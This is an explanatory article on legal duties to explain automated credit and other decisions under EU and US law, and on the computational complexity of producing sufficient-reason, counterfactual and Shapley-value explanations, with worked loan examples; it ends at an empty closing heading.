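# Explanation duties in AI law and the computational complexity of explaining machine-learning models

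## What explanations are for and what it means for a problem to be hard

Banks, employers, insurers and public authorities use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. These models are rules that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. Lawmakers have responded with explanation duties, which are legal requirements to give reasons for, or information about, an automated decision. Computational complexity theory studies how much work any method must do to solve a given problem. Researchers have recently applied it to explaining what a model has done, and found that for many models no efficient method can produce certain kinds of explanation, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Whether this makes a particular duty hard to meet depends on what the duty requires and which model the decision-maker uses.

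### A refused loan

A lender in Germany turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court hearing her appeal noted that the lender could not have supplied the missing information either, because it did not have it. From 20 November 2026, however, SCHUFA must disclose what influences its score most, as Schaaf reported in *Schufa* (2026).

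OQ might have wanted any of four things, and people often use the word "transparency" for all of them.

She might have wanted access to the program code, the weights (the numbers that a model has learned from past data) and the record of what the computer did with her file. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, a Stanford philosophy thesis, borrows from the philosopher Kathleen Creel a distinction between knowing the algorithm, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in one particular run, including the data that went in. Since OQ suspected wrong entries, the record of the run would probably have served her best, and she could have used it without reading any code. A reader with access to everything may still not understand how a system reaches its results. Kearns discusses a neural network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and notes that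 even the designers of such a network can have little idea how it arrives at a diagnosis.

A model simple enough to read would have given her something different. By the strict test in Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a person must be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. SCHUFA's new score comes close. SCHUFA describes a scale from 100 to 999 and twelve criteria that each earn points, which a consumer can add up herself. The older score used about a hundred criteria, according to Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026). But a readable model helps only the people whom lenders judge by it. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25 percent of the firms that had used its industry scores were using the new one, and about half of all customers were expected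 to use it by the end of 2026. Hesse also relays a finding by the German news organisations NDR and Süddeutsche Zeitung that SCHUFA runs other scores alongside it, some of them more complex, including one for mortgages.

An explanation computed afterwards leaves the model unchanged. A separate procedure runs the finished model on chosen inputs and produces a statement about one decision, for instance that the model would have accepted the application had the reported income been $10,000 higher. Such a statement can be true and useful while revealing almost nothing about how the model works. Lipton points out that people explain themselves in the same way, giving reasons for their actions although nobody can read the workings of their brains. The worry is that a lender could offer a soothing story. Lipton considered it an open question how anyone could prove an explanation "correct and not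 merely appeasing", and argued that an explanation meant for contesting a decision must make claims that someone could show to be false. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand the automated decision and to challenge it.

Trust, the last and loosest of these ideas, is an attitude of the person who deals with the system. Lipton observes that if trust means confidence that the model predicts accurately, good test results would be enough and an explanation would add nothing. Trust might instead mean confidence that the model will do well at what people really care about, which can differ from what it was trained to do. Lipton's example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risks. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, but only because hospitals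 had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have endangered them, and a doctor who understood the model would have trusted it less.

In much writing on explainable AI (XAI, the field that builds such explanations), transparency leads to explanations, and explanations lead to trust. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026), for example, introduces explanations about changed inputs as a source of "increased transparency, trust and potentially better decision making". Kearns argues that explanations can reduce trust and that people can trust without them. A mechanic who accurately explains that he hit the hood with a wrench and the car started has given his customer a reason to go elsewhere, while soldiers trust a platoon leader who explains nothing. Germany's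 new score has already produced a case like the mechanic's. The federation of consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), gathered reports from its advice centres of people whose scores fell when the new score was introduced, some markedly, with no apparent change in their behaviour. These people can check the addition, but that does not tell them whether the points are fair.

So the chain is a claim that needs examining. Its earlier link, from transparency to explanation, also leaves out the practical step of computing the explanation.

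### Five kinds of model

How much computing that takes depends heavily on the model. All the models below take a list of *features*, which are facts such as income or the number of late payments. Most of the complexity results assume that each feature has only a few distinct values, usually just yes and no.

A *linear model* multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and accepts if the total passes a threshold. A table of points is a familiar example. The American credit scorer FICO has cited ease of interpretation as a reason for using a model of this kind. But the weights can mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

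A *decision tree* is a flow chart of questions in which each path ends in a decision. An applicant can easily follow her own path even when the whole tree is too large for anyone to grasp. For example, a tree that asks twenty yes/no questions on every path has more than a million endpoints.

A *tree ensemble*, such as a random forest, combines the outputs of many trees, often hundreds, by voting or averaging. Each tree may be readable on its own, but the decision depends on all the trees together.

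A *nearest-neighbour classifier* keeps its past cases, finds the few that most resemble the new one, and gives the answer that most of them had. Its answers depend on the stored cases and on how the designer chose to measure resemblance, not on learned weights that could be published.

A *ReLU neural network* (ReLU is short for "rectified linear unit") passes the features through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A single unit is easy to understand, but a large network may contain millions of weights.

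None of these types is inherently readable. Lipton argues that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about very large sets of individually simple rules. Researchers who want readable trees therefore limit their size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps their depth.

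### Questions about a decision, and what size does to them

Suppose a lender's model takes in sixty yes/no features and has refused an applicant. Deciding whether she could reverse the refusal by changing at most *k* of her answers is a *decision problem*, because the reply is yes or no. Finding the smallest number of changes that would reverse it is an *optimisation problem*. Counting the applications within *k* changes of hers that the model would accept is a *counting problem*. Solving either of the last two also solves the decision problem, since the refusal can be reversed if the smallest number is at most *k*, or equivalently if the count is above zero. A proof that the decision problem is hard therefore shows that the other two are at least as hard.

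An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, which is what computer scientists usually mean by "efficient". In explanation problems, the input includes the model itself, so a network with a million weights makes the input large even when the application form is short. The class *P* contains the decision problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. Deciding whether a linear model accepts an applicant is in P, since it takes one multiplication per feature, a sum and a comparison.

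A crude way to find the smallest set of features that settles a decision is to test every subset. Twenty features have 2²⁰ subsets, or 1,048,576, and a computer that tests a million per second finishes in about a second. Sixty features have 2⁶⁰ subsets, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, and the same computer needs roughly 36,500 years. A computer a thousand times faster would still need more than 36 years, and ten extra features would cancel its advantage, because each new feature doubles the number of subsets. By contrast, an algorithm whose steps grow with the cube of the number of features would go from 8,000 steps for twenty features to 216,000 for sixty.

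The crude method can still work when the limit is small. With *k* fixed at three, there are only 36,050 ways to change one, two or three answers out of sixty. The hard cases arise when *k* is part of the question and may be large.

### The classes beyond P

A decision problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has evidence that someone can check in polynomial time. The applicant's question is in NP because the evidence for a "yes" is the altered application, which the lender can check by running the model on it and counting the changes. Finding that application may be harder than checking it.

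In *coNP*, "no" answers have evidence that can be checked quickly. For example, the claim might be that low income and a late payment guaranteed the refusal, whatever the other features were. A single application that shares those two facts but is accepted by the model would refute this claim. If the claim is true, there may be no comparably short proof, and the direct way to confirm it is to check all 2⁵⁸ settings of the other features.

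A further question is whether any set of at most *k* features settles the refusal in this sense. A candidate set can be written in one line, but checking it means solving the coNP problem just described. Questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every response, the result holds?" make up *Σ₂ᵖ*, the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of classes in which each level adds one more alternation between "there is" and "for every". Theorists commonly conjecture that Σ₂ᵖ is strictly larger than NP. If so, the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ lie outside NP, and their "yes" answers do not always have evidence that can be checked in polynomial time.

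*#P*, pronounced "sharp P", is the counting counterpart of NP. One problem in #P is counting how many of the possible applications a model would accept. Counting solutions can be hard even when it is easy to decide whether one exists. With a linear model, setting each feature to its most favourable value shows whether any application would succeed. But counting the successful applications exactly is as hard as any problem in #P if the weights can be arbitrarily large whole numbers.

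### How a hardness proof works

Nobody has proved that any problem in NP lacks a polynomial-time algorithm, so theorists compare problems instead. Problem A *reduces* to problem B if a quick translation lets any method for B solve A as well, which makes B at least as hard as A. To show that an explanation problem is hard, one therefore translates a problem already known to be hard *into* the explanation problem.

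The usual starting point, and the one that Artelt and colleagues use for their own theorems, is a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. It consists of a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or *c*" or "*a* or not *b* or *d*", and asks whether some choice of yes and no for the letters satisfies them all. A simple translation turns it into a question about a refused loan:

1. Let each letter be a feature, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.
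2. Build a ReLU network with one unit per condition. For "*a* or *b* or *c*" the unit computes max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − *c*), which is 1 if all three are 0 and otherwise 0. Where a condition contains "not *b*", put 1 − *b* in place of *b*.
3. Add up the units. The sum is the number of broken conditions, and the network accepts only when it is zero.
4. Take an applicant who answered no to everything. If the network accepts her, the puzzle has a solution. If it refuses her, ask whether any change to her answers would get her accepted.

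The answer is yes exactly when the puzzle has a solution. So a fast method that worked for every ReLU network to decide whether a refused applicant could be accepted would also solve 3-SAT fast. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, the applicant's question is NP-hard for these networks. It is also in NP, because a successful application is easy to check, so it is NP-complete.

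Such a result rests on the assumption that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but no one has proved. If P equaled NP, every problem in NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Even if P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, so there may still be an algorithm faster than trying every subset.

Hardness is also a worst-case property, meaning that any algorithm that gives the right answer on every input must be slow on some of them. A particular lender's model may or may not be among those. Artelt and colleagues caution that an explanation may be hard to compute in this sense and still be practical. Hardness also implies little about one small model of fixed size. SCHUFA's twelve criteria have 4,096 subsets, which a laptop can check almost instantly. A hundred criteria, as in the older score, have about 10³⁰ subsets, too many to check one by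 one, so finding the smallest decisive set would require a shortcut that the model's structure happened to allow.

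## What current laws require to be explained

The main European and American explanation duties use words such as "meaningful", "clear" and "specific", and contain nothing like "the smallest set of facts that settles the decision". To judge whether a lender can meet a duty, one must first work out what those words require. Five things affect how much computing the lender has to do: how long the explanation may be, how closely it must agree with what the model did (its *fidelity*), whether it may leave anything out, whether it must be the best of its kind (for instance, the shortest), and how soon the person must receive it.

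### Information about "the logic involved"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, places its duty on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A controller may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least offer human intervention and let the person give their view and contest the decision. In OQ's case, the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be such an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so a scoring company cannot always avoid the duty by saying that its customers make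 the decisions.

The duty to explain comes from Article 15(1)(h), not from Article 22, which does not mention explanations. Article 15(1)(h) gives people the right to obtain, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" and an account of the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to give the same information without a request when they obtain someone's data. Article 12 requires controllers to write concisely and intelligibly, in clear and plain language, and normally to answer a request within one month, or within three if it is complex.

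The leading judgment on "meaningful information" is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was in fact very good. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that the company had not met its duty. The company gave her no further information, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, considered that it had done enough. CK sued again, and a Vienna court had to decide what information the company was required to give her.

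That court appointed an expert, who proposed nearly full disclosure. The expert said CK should receive the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she had been given for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The company should also supply the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

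The Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard, holding that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step would meet the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A controller can therefore fail by disclosing too much, but the Court did not specify how much detail it may leave out. The word "actually" rules out a generic or invented account. If the Austrian court confirmed that the company's real assessment differed from the favourable result it had sent to CK, the company would have to explain the difference.

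The Court added that the complexity of the processing does not release a controller from the duty. It was referring to how complicated the automated decision-making is, which differs from the computational complexity of explaining it. A controller that cited computational complexity would probably still have little success, since it chose the model.

In one passage, the Court came close to endorsing *counterfactual* explanations, which describe a changed input that gets a different output. It wrote that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. But the Court offered this as one acceptable form among others, and it did not require the change to be the smallest possible or one that CK could realistically make. The expert's list of data included her address, so telling her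 that she would have got the contract at a different address would seem to fit the passage, even if a smaller change would also have been enough.

Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would reveal a business secret. The Court rejected such a blanket rule. A controller that believes information is protected must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. CK has no automatic right to those scores, so an official or a judge may have to check whether the company's account is true.

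### The AI Act's duties to deployers and to affected people

The GDPR right covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and it gives little guidance on how a lender that buys a model is to understand it. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, addresses both gaps for *high-risk* systems. The *provider*, who develops a system, must equip the *deployer*, who uses it on people, to interpret its output. The deployer must then explain individual decisions. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

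The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions containing "concise, complete, correct and clear information", but this standard applies to the instructions, not to explanations of individual decisions. The instructions must state how accurately the system predicted in testing, but Article 13 requires no corresponding figure for how well an explanation agrees with the system. Providers must describe the system's technical ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such ability may have nothing to report. According to recital 72, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 72*, the aim is to let deployers understand how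 the system works and its strengths and limitations.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to deliver a system so that the people supervising it while it runs can understand its capacities and limitations, notice when they are relying on it too readily, override or stop it, and "correctly interpret" its output. Two qualifications soften the requirement of fidelity that "correctly" seems to impose. Overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the standard of correct interpretation takes into account the tools and methods available. If the only available tool gives a rough approximation of the model, a provider could argue that the overseer needs nothing better.

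Article 86 of the Act, rather than Article 13 or 14, gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person similarly significantly, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Article 86 does not set a length for the explanation, a deadline for providing it or a test of its fidelity.

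A deployer can describe the system's role without computing anything. It might write that a clerk reviewed the application after the model scored it, and that the lender refuses everyone below a certain score. The "main elements" are harder to describe. They are elements of the whole decision, so they may include things the clerk noticed that were not in the model's input. If the score determined the decision, however, the main elements are presumably the facts that most affected the score, and the deployer needs a method for finding them.

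To explain a decision, the deployer also needs information from the provider, which OQ's lender lacked. Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer alone, so the duty's value depends heavily on what the provider has passed on under Article 13.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it covers a lender whose staff weigh a score against other evidence. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues in a commentary that the new right may have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, which campaigned for Article 86, reads it more ambitiously and holds that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively. The article does not mention challenges,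 although the CJEU based much of its reading of the GDPR on the purpose of enabling them.

### The 2026 delay and the uncertain start of Article 86

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

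Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, did not move with them. The amending regulation changes neither its wording nor its starting date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act as a whole still became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, written before the amendment, gives the same date for Article 86 (Sozialministerium, 2025). Under the Act's text, people in the EU have therefore had this right since August 2026.

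The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act may have little effect before December 2027, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. A credit applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which plainly includes credit scoring.

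The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. It concerns high-risk systems already on the market or in service before Chapter III starts to apply. As amended by the European Parliament and Council, it applies the Act to the operators of these systems, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, the rule exempts the operators of every Annex III system now in use from the whole Act, including Article 86, except for the ban on certain practices. A credit model that a lender installed in 2025 and never significantly redesigned could remain exempt even after 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A lender's lawyer would certainly argue for the literal reading, but a court might hesitate to accept it, because Article 86 would then have had almost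 nothing to apply to for its first sixteen months.

Even if the right does apply now, deployers must answer requests without the instructions that Article 13 will eventually entitle them to.

The amending regulation leaves Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR unchanged. Under it, the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, except when sensitive data is used to detect bias and in some supervised testing. The regulation came from the European Commission's package of November 2025, which also contained a separate proposal to amend the GDPR, including Article 22. For a European applicant rejected by an algorithm, the firmest basis for demanding an explanation is the GDPR right as the CJEU interpreted it in 2025.

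### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law took a narrower approach much earlier. Since 1976 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required creditors to give reasons for *adverse action*, which includes refusing an application, closing an account or declining to raise a credit limit. The creditor must send the applicant a written statement of specific reasons or tell her how to get one. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the creditor thirty days from receiving a completed application to do this. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision.

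The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) collects the relevant wording. Under Regulation B, a creditor's statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the ...". Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The Official Interpretations, a commentary published with the regulation, add that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor that uses a scoring system may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. But creditors "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the creditor must say so but need not explain how a car's age relates to repaying a loan.

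This duty is stricter than the European ones in some respects, because the reasons given must be accurate and include every principal one, but it is easier to satisfy because a short list of factors is enough. The applicant learns what counted against her but not how much she would have to change. The regulation does not set a number of reasons, although the Official Interpretations say that more than four are unlikely to help.

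The interpretations also do not prescribe a way of choosing the principal reasons. They accept choosing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, where the average is taken over either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, and both can comply. Both work only if each factor earns its own points, as in a table like SCHUFA's. A tree ensemble or a neural network produces no such points, so its user must find another way to decide which factors were principal.

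A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), requires anyone who takes adverse action using a credit score from a consumer report to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. This applies to employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. The factors must be listed "in the order of their importance" according to their effect on the score, and there can generally be no more than four, or five if recent inquiries about the consumer were a key factor (CFPB, 2024). Disclosing these factors does not satisfy the separate ECOA duty to give reasons for the refusal itself.

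### The withdrawn American guidance

In the 2022 circular, the bureau said that creditors must give the specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons. Failure to understand its own methods was no defence, and a creditor could not lawfully use a complex algorithm that left it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the bureau wrote that explanations computed afterwards only approximate the model. Creditors "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", it added, which might be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

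The other circular, which the CFPB released in September 2023 and printed in the Federal Register the following April, covered the checklist of common reasons on the bureau's sample forms. Creditors could not simply tick the nearest item if it was loosely true but too general to tell the customer what had happened. If an algorithm refused an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the creditor thought the profession mattered because of its effect on income. A bank that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of business.

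Neither circular is still in force. In *Withdrawn Guidance*, the CFPB (2025) lists both among the many guidance documents issued since 2011 that it withdrew on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a legal advocacy group, counted 67 withdrawn documents. According to the NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau's main stated reason was a general policy against issuing guidance. The bureau did not dispute the content of any document and left open the possibility of reinstating some. NCLC (2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn texts in court.

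The withdrawal did not remove the duty. The bureau itself describes circulars as statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on outsiders. The wording on specific, principal and accurate reasons comes from the Act, Regulation B and the Official Interpretations, and that wording makes no exception for complicated models. However, the regulator is no longer publicly committed to that reading. The withdrawal matters more for the footnote on validating approximations, because the quoted parts of the regulation and the interpretations do not explicitly state the same requirement.

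### How precise the duties are

None of these laws requires the shortest explanation or the closest counterfactual. The FCRA comes nearest, since listing the four most important factors in order means solving an optimisation problem, but the quoted wording does not specify how to measure importance. A proof that finding the smallest reasons is intractable for some model therefore does not by itself show that the model's user cannot comply.

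The laws are stricter about whether explanations are true. A European controller must describe what it actually did, and an American creditor must name the factors it actually considered, so a plausible explanation that misstates the decision breaches either duty. But no law in the table below requires anyone to prove that an explanation agrees with the model, or sets a minimum level of agreement.

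| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Length and form | Agreement with the model | Required contents | Best of its kind? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller to the person, on request | Concise and intelligible; no fixed length | Must reflect what the controller "actually applied"; no measure or proof | Relevant information on procedure and principles; not the full algorithm | No | One month, or three if complex |
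| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Concise, clear instructions | Instructions must be correct; no measure for explanations | Complete instructions covering listed items | No | With the system; from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider to the deployer's overseers | No set form | Overseers must be able to interpret output "correctly", given available tools | Enough to understand capacities and limitations | No | While the system is in use; same starting date |
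| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the affected person, on request | Clear; no fixed length | No standard beyond "meaningful" | The system's role and the decision's main elements | No | No deadline; on the text, available since 2 August 2026 |
| ECOA and Regulation B | Creditor to applicant | Specific; no fixed number of reasons | Must accurately describe the factors used; no measure or proof | Every principal reason; not how or why it counted | No | Generally 30 days |
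| FCRA key factors | User of a credit score to the consumer | Generally up to four factors | Must be factors that lowered the score; no measure or proof | The score and its key factors | Ranked by importance; no method specified | With notice of the adverse action |

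## Turning a legal demand into a precise guarantee

A programmer cannot compute "the main elements of the decision" or its "principal reasons" without a definition precise enough to tell a correct output from a wrong one. American regulators have come closest to supplying one, with the two averaging methods in the Official Interpretations. Both methods find the principal reasons by subtracting scores from averages, sorting the differences and reporting the largest few. The relevant part of the Interpretations, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, also accepts any other method with "substantially similar" results.

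The arithmetic settles questions that the word "principal" leaves open. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that the arithmetic ignores the cutoff for approval, so it finds the applicant's most extreme deficiencies. A search for the easiest route to approval would instead find near-misses, which may be different factors. Either set could fairly be called the main reasons. The commentary removes the choice only where a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, in which case the creditor must name that fact.

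Suppose a lender approves an application if the applicant has a steady income and no past default, or if she has collateral, a guarantor and savings. The rule doesn't use points, so the averages don't help. An applicant who meets all five conditions gets her loan and asks for the main reasons.

### Facts that settle the decision

She might mean the facts that guaranteed her approval. If *f* is the model and *x* is her list of features, a *sufficient reason* for the decision *f*(*x*) is a set *S* of features such that *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *z* that agrees with *x* on *S*. Steady income and no past default form a sufficient reason, because the lender would have approved her whatever the rest of her application contained. Collateral, guarantor and savings form another.

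The definition allows a sufficient reason to include superfluous facts. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) observe in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that a complete input is always a sufficient reason for its own result. A lender could therefore satisfy the definition by giving the applicant's entire application back as the explanation.

To prevent this, researchers add one of two conditions on size. A sufficient reason is *subset-minimal* if removing any feature from it destroys the guarantee. It is *smallest* if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. Every smallest reason is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal reason need not be smallest (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026, *Unifying Formal Explanations*). In the example, both sets are subset-minimal, but only the set containing income and default record is smallest. No statute specifies which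 condition to use, and a shorter reason is not always more useful. An applicant who is about to leave her job would learn more from the three-item reason, because it will still hold after she leaves.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) includes subset-minimality in its definition of "sufficient reason", so readers who move between papers need to check which meaning applies. Under its definitions, a model decides *because* of a set of facts only if that set is the decision's only sufficient reason. By this standard, the lender cannot accurately say that it approved the applicant because of her income and default record, since the other three facts would also have been enough. The accurate statement joins the two sets with "or", and the paper calls this the *complete reason*.

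### Changes that reverse it

The applicant might instead mean the facts without which she would have been refused the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for approvals as well as refusals. A *counterfactual* is an input *y* with *f*(*y*) ≠ *f*(*x*), and the *closest* counterfactual minimises a chosen measure of the change from *x* to *y*. The simplest measure is the number of features that differ.

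Removing any single fact from the applicant with all five leaves one route to approval intact. Reversing the result requires removing one fact from each group, for example the steady income and the guarantor. There are six such pairs, all equally close, and the definition lets the lender choose which one to mention.

Now suppose a lender refuses an applicant whose only strength is that she has never defaulted. Her closest counterfactual is the same application with a steady income, which is one change away. She would also have got the loan with collateral, a guarantor and savings together, but that takes three changes.

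In her case, the definitions disagree even about an ordinary sentence such as "we refused you for lack of a steady income". The sentence is true as a counterfactual, since a steady income alone would have reversed the refusal, but false as a sufficient reason, because people without one can still get a loan by the other route. The lack of a steady income together with the lack of any one of the other three items guaranteed her refusal. The missing income appears in all three of these sufficient reasons, and Darwiche and Hirth prove that changing a single feature that appears in every sufficient reason always reverses the decision.

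### Probabilities and scores

Absolute guarantees can produce very long reasons, because one odd combination of features is enough to break them. Many researchers therefore accept a guarantee that usually holds. A *probabilistic sufficient reason* is a set *S* for which

Pr( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* agrees with *x* on *S* ) ≥ δ,

where *z* comes from a stated distribution of inputs and δ is a stated threshold. With δ = 1, and a distribution that gives every input some chance, this is the ordinary sufficient reason again.

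Barceló and colleagues give the example of a journal that tells an author it accepts only one in twenty papers that do not cite it. Their formal version counts the accepted inputs that share the given facts, which is equivalent to treating every other feature as an independent coin flip. Suppose we fix only the steady income of the applicant with all five facts. Half the time the default record is also clean, which leads to approval, and the other route succeeds in one eighth of the remaining cases, so the probability of approval is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 9/16. With a threshold of 0.5, "steady income" is therefore a complete and correct explanation. With a threshold of 0.6 it is not, but income plus collateral is, because it gives a probability of 5/8. Above 0.75, only sets of facts that guarantee approval qualify.

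Adding a fact to an explanation can also lower the probability. For example, an applicant may have a past default and the other four facts in her favour. If the explanation lists only her collateral and guarantor, the approval holds with probability 5/8. If the lender adds the past default, the probability falls to 1/2, because her income no longer helps and approval depends only on her savings.

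An *attribution score* answers a different question, namely how much each feature contributed. The best-known is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability of approval when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest are coin flips. For *n* features, the score of feature *i* is

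φ(*i*) = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

summed over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. Put less compactly, one fixes the five features one after another, credits each with the change in probability it brings, and averages over all 120 possible orders. With nothing fixed, the lender approves with probability 11/32. Fixing steady income at that point raises the figure to 9/16, a gain of 7/32. Fixing it after the clean default record gains 7/16. If collateral, guarantor and savings are already in place, it gains nothing.

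The probability of approval equals the probability that the income route succeeds, plus the probability that the collateral route succeeds, minus the probability that both do. Shapley values add and subtract in the same way, so the averages can be found more quickly by calculating the values for each of these three terms and combining them.

- As the features become fixed, the probability for the income route rises from 1/4 to 1, which two features share equally: 3/8 each.
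- The probability for the collateral route rises from 1/8 to 1, which three features share: 7/24 each.
- The probability that both succeed rises from 1/32 to 1, which all five share: 31/160 each.

Steady income and no past default therefore score 3/8 − 31/160, or about 0.181 each. Collateral, guarantor and savings score 7/24 − 31/160, or about 0.098 each. The five scores add up to about 0.656, the difference between certainty (1) and 11/32.

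For the refused applicant, the same method gives −0.366 for the missing income, −0.032 for each of the other missing items and +0.119 for the clean record. These scores are easy to rank, which suits a duty to list factors in order of importance. But she cannot learn from them that collateral makes no difference without both a guarantor and savings, or that an income alone would have been enough.

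### One decision or the whole model

All these explanations are *local*, meaning that each concerns one applicant. A *global* explanation describes the model over all inputs. Bassan and colleagues define a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every possible input. The lender's rule has only one, the full set of five features, because each feature affects the result for at least one applicant. Bassan and colleagues note that a global sufficient reason in this strict sense often includes nearly every feature, so it is not very informative.

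Averaging over applicants makes it more informative. The average is the probability that a randomly drawn applicant gets the same result as a second applicant, drawn at random from those who match her on a chosen set of features. This probability is 107/128, or about 0.84, when they match on income and default record, and about 0.67 when they match on collateral, guarantor and savings. So income and default record account for more of this lender's behaviour, even though the other set has more features.

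### Which guarantee serves which purpose

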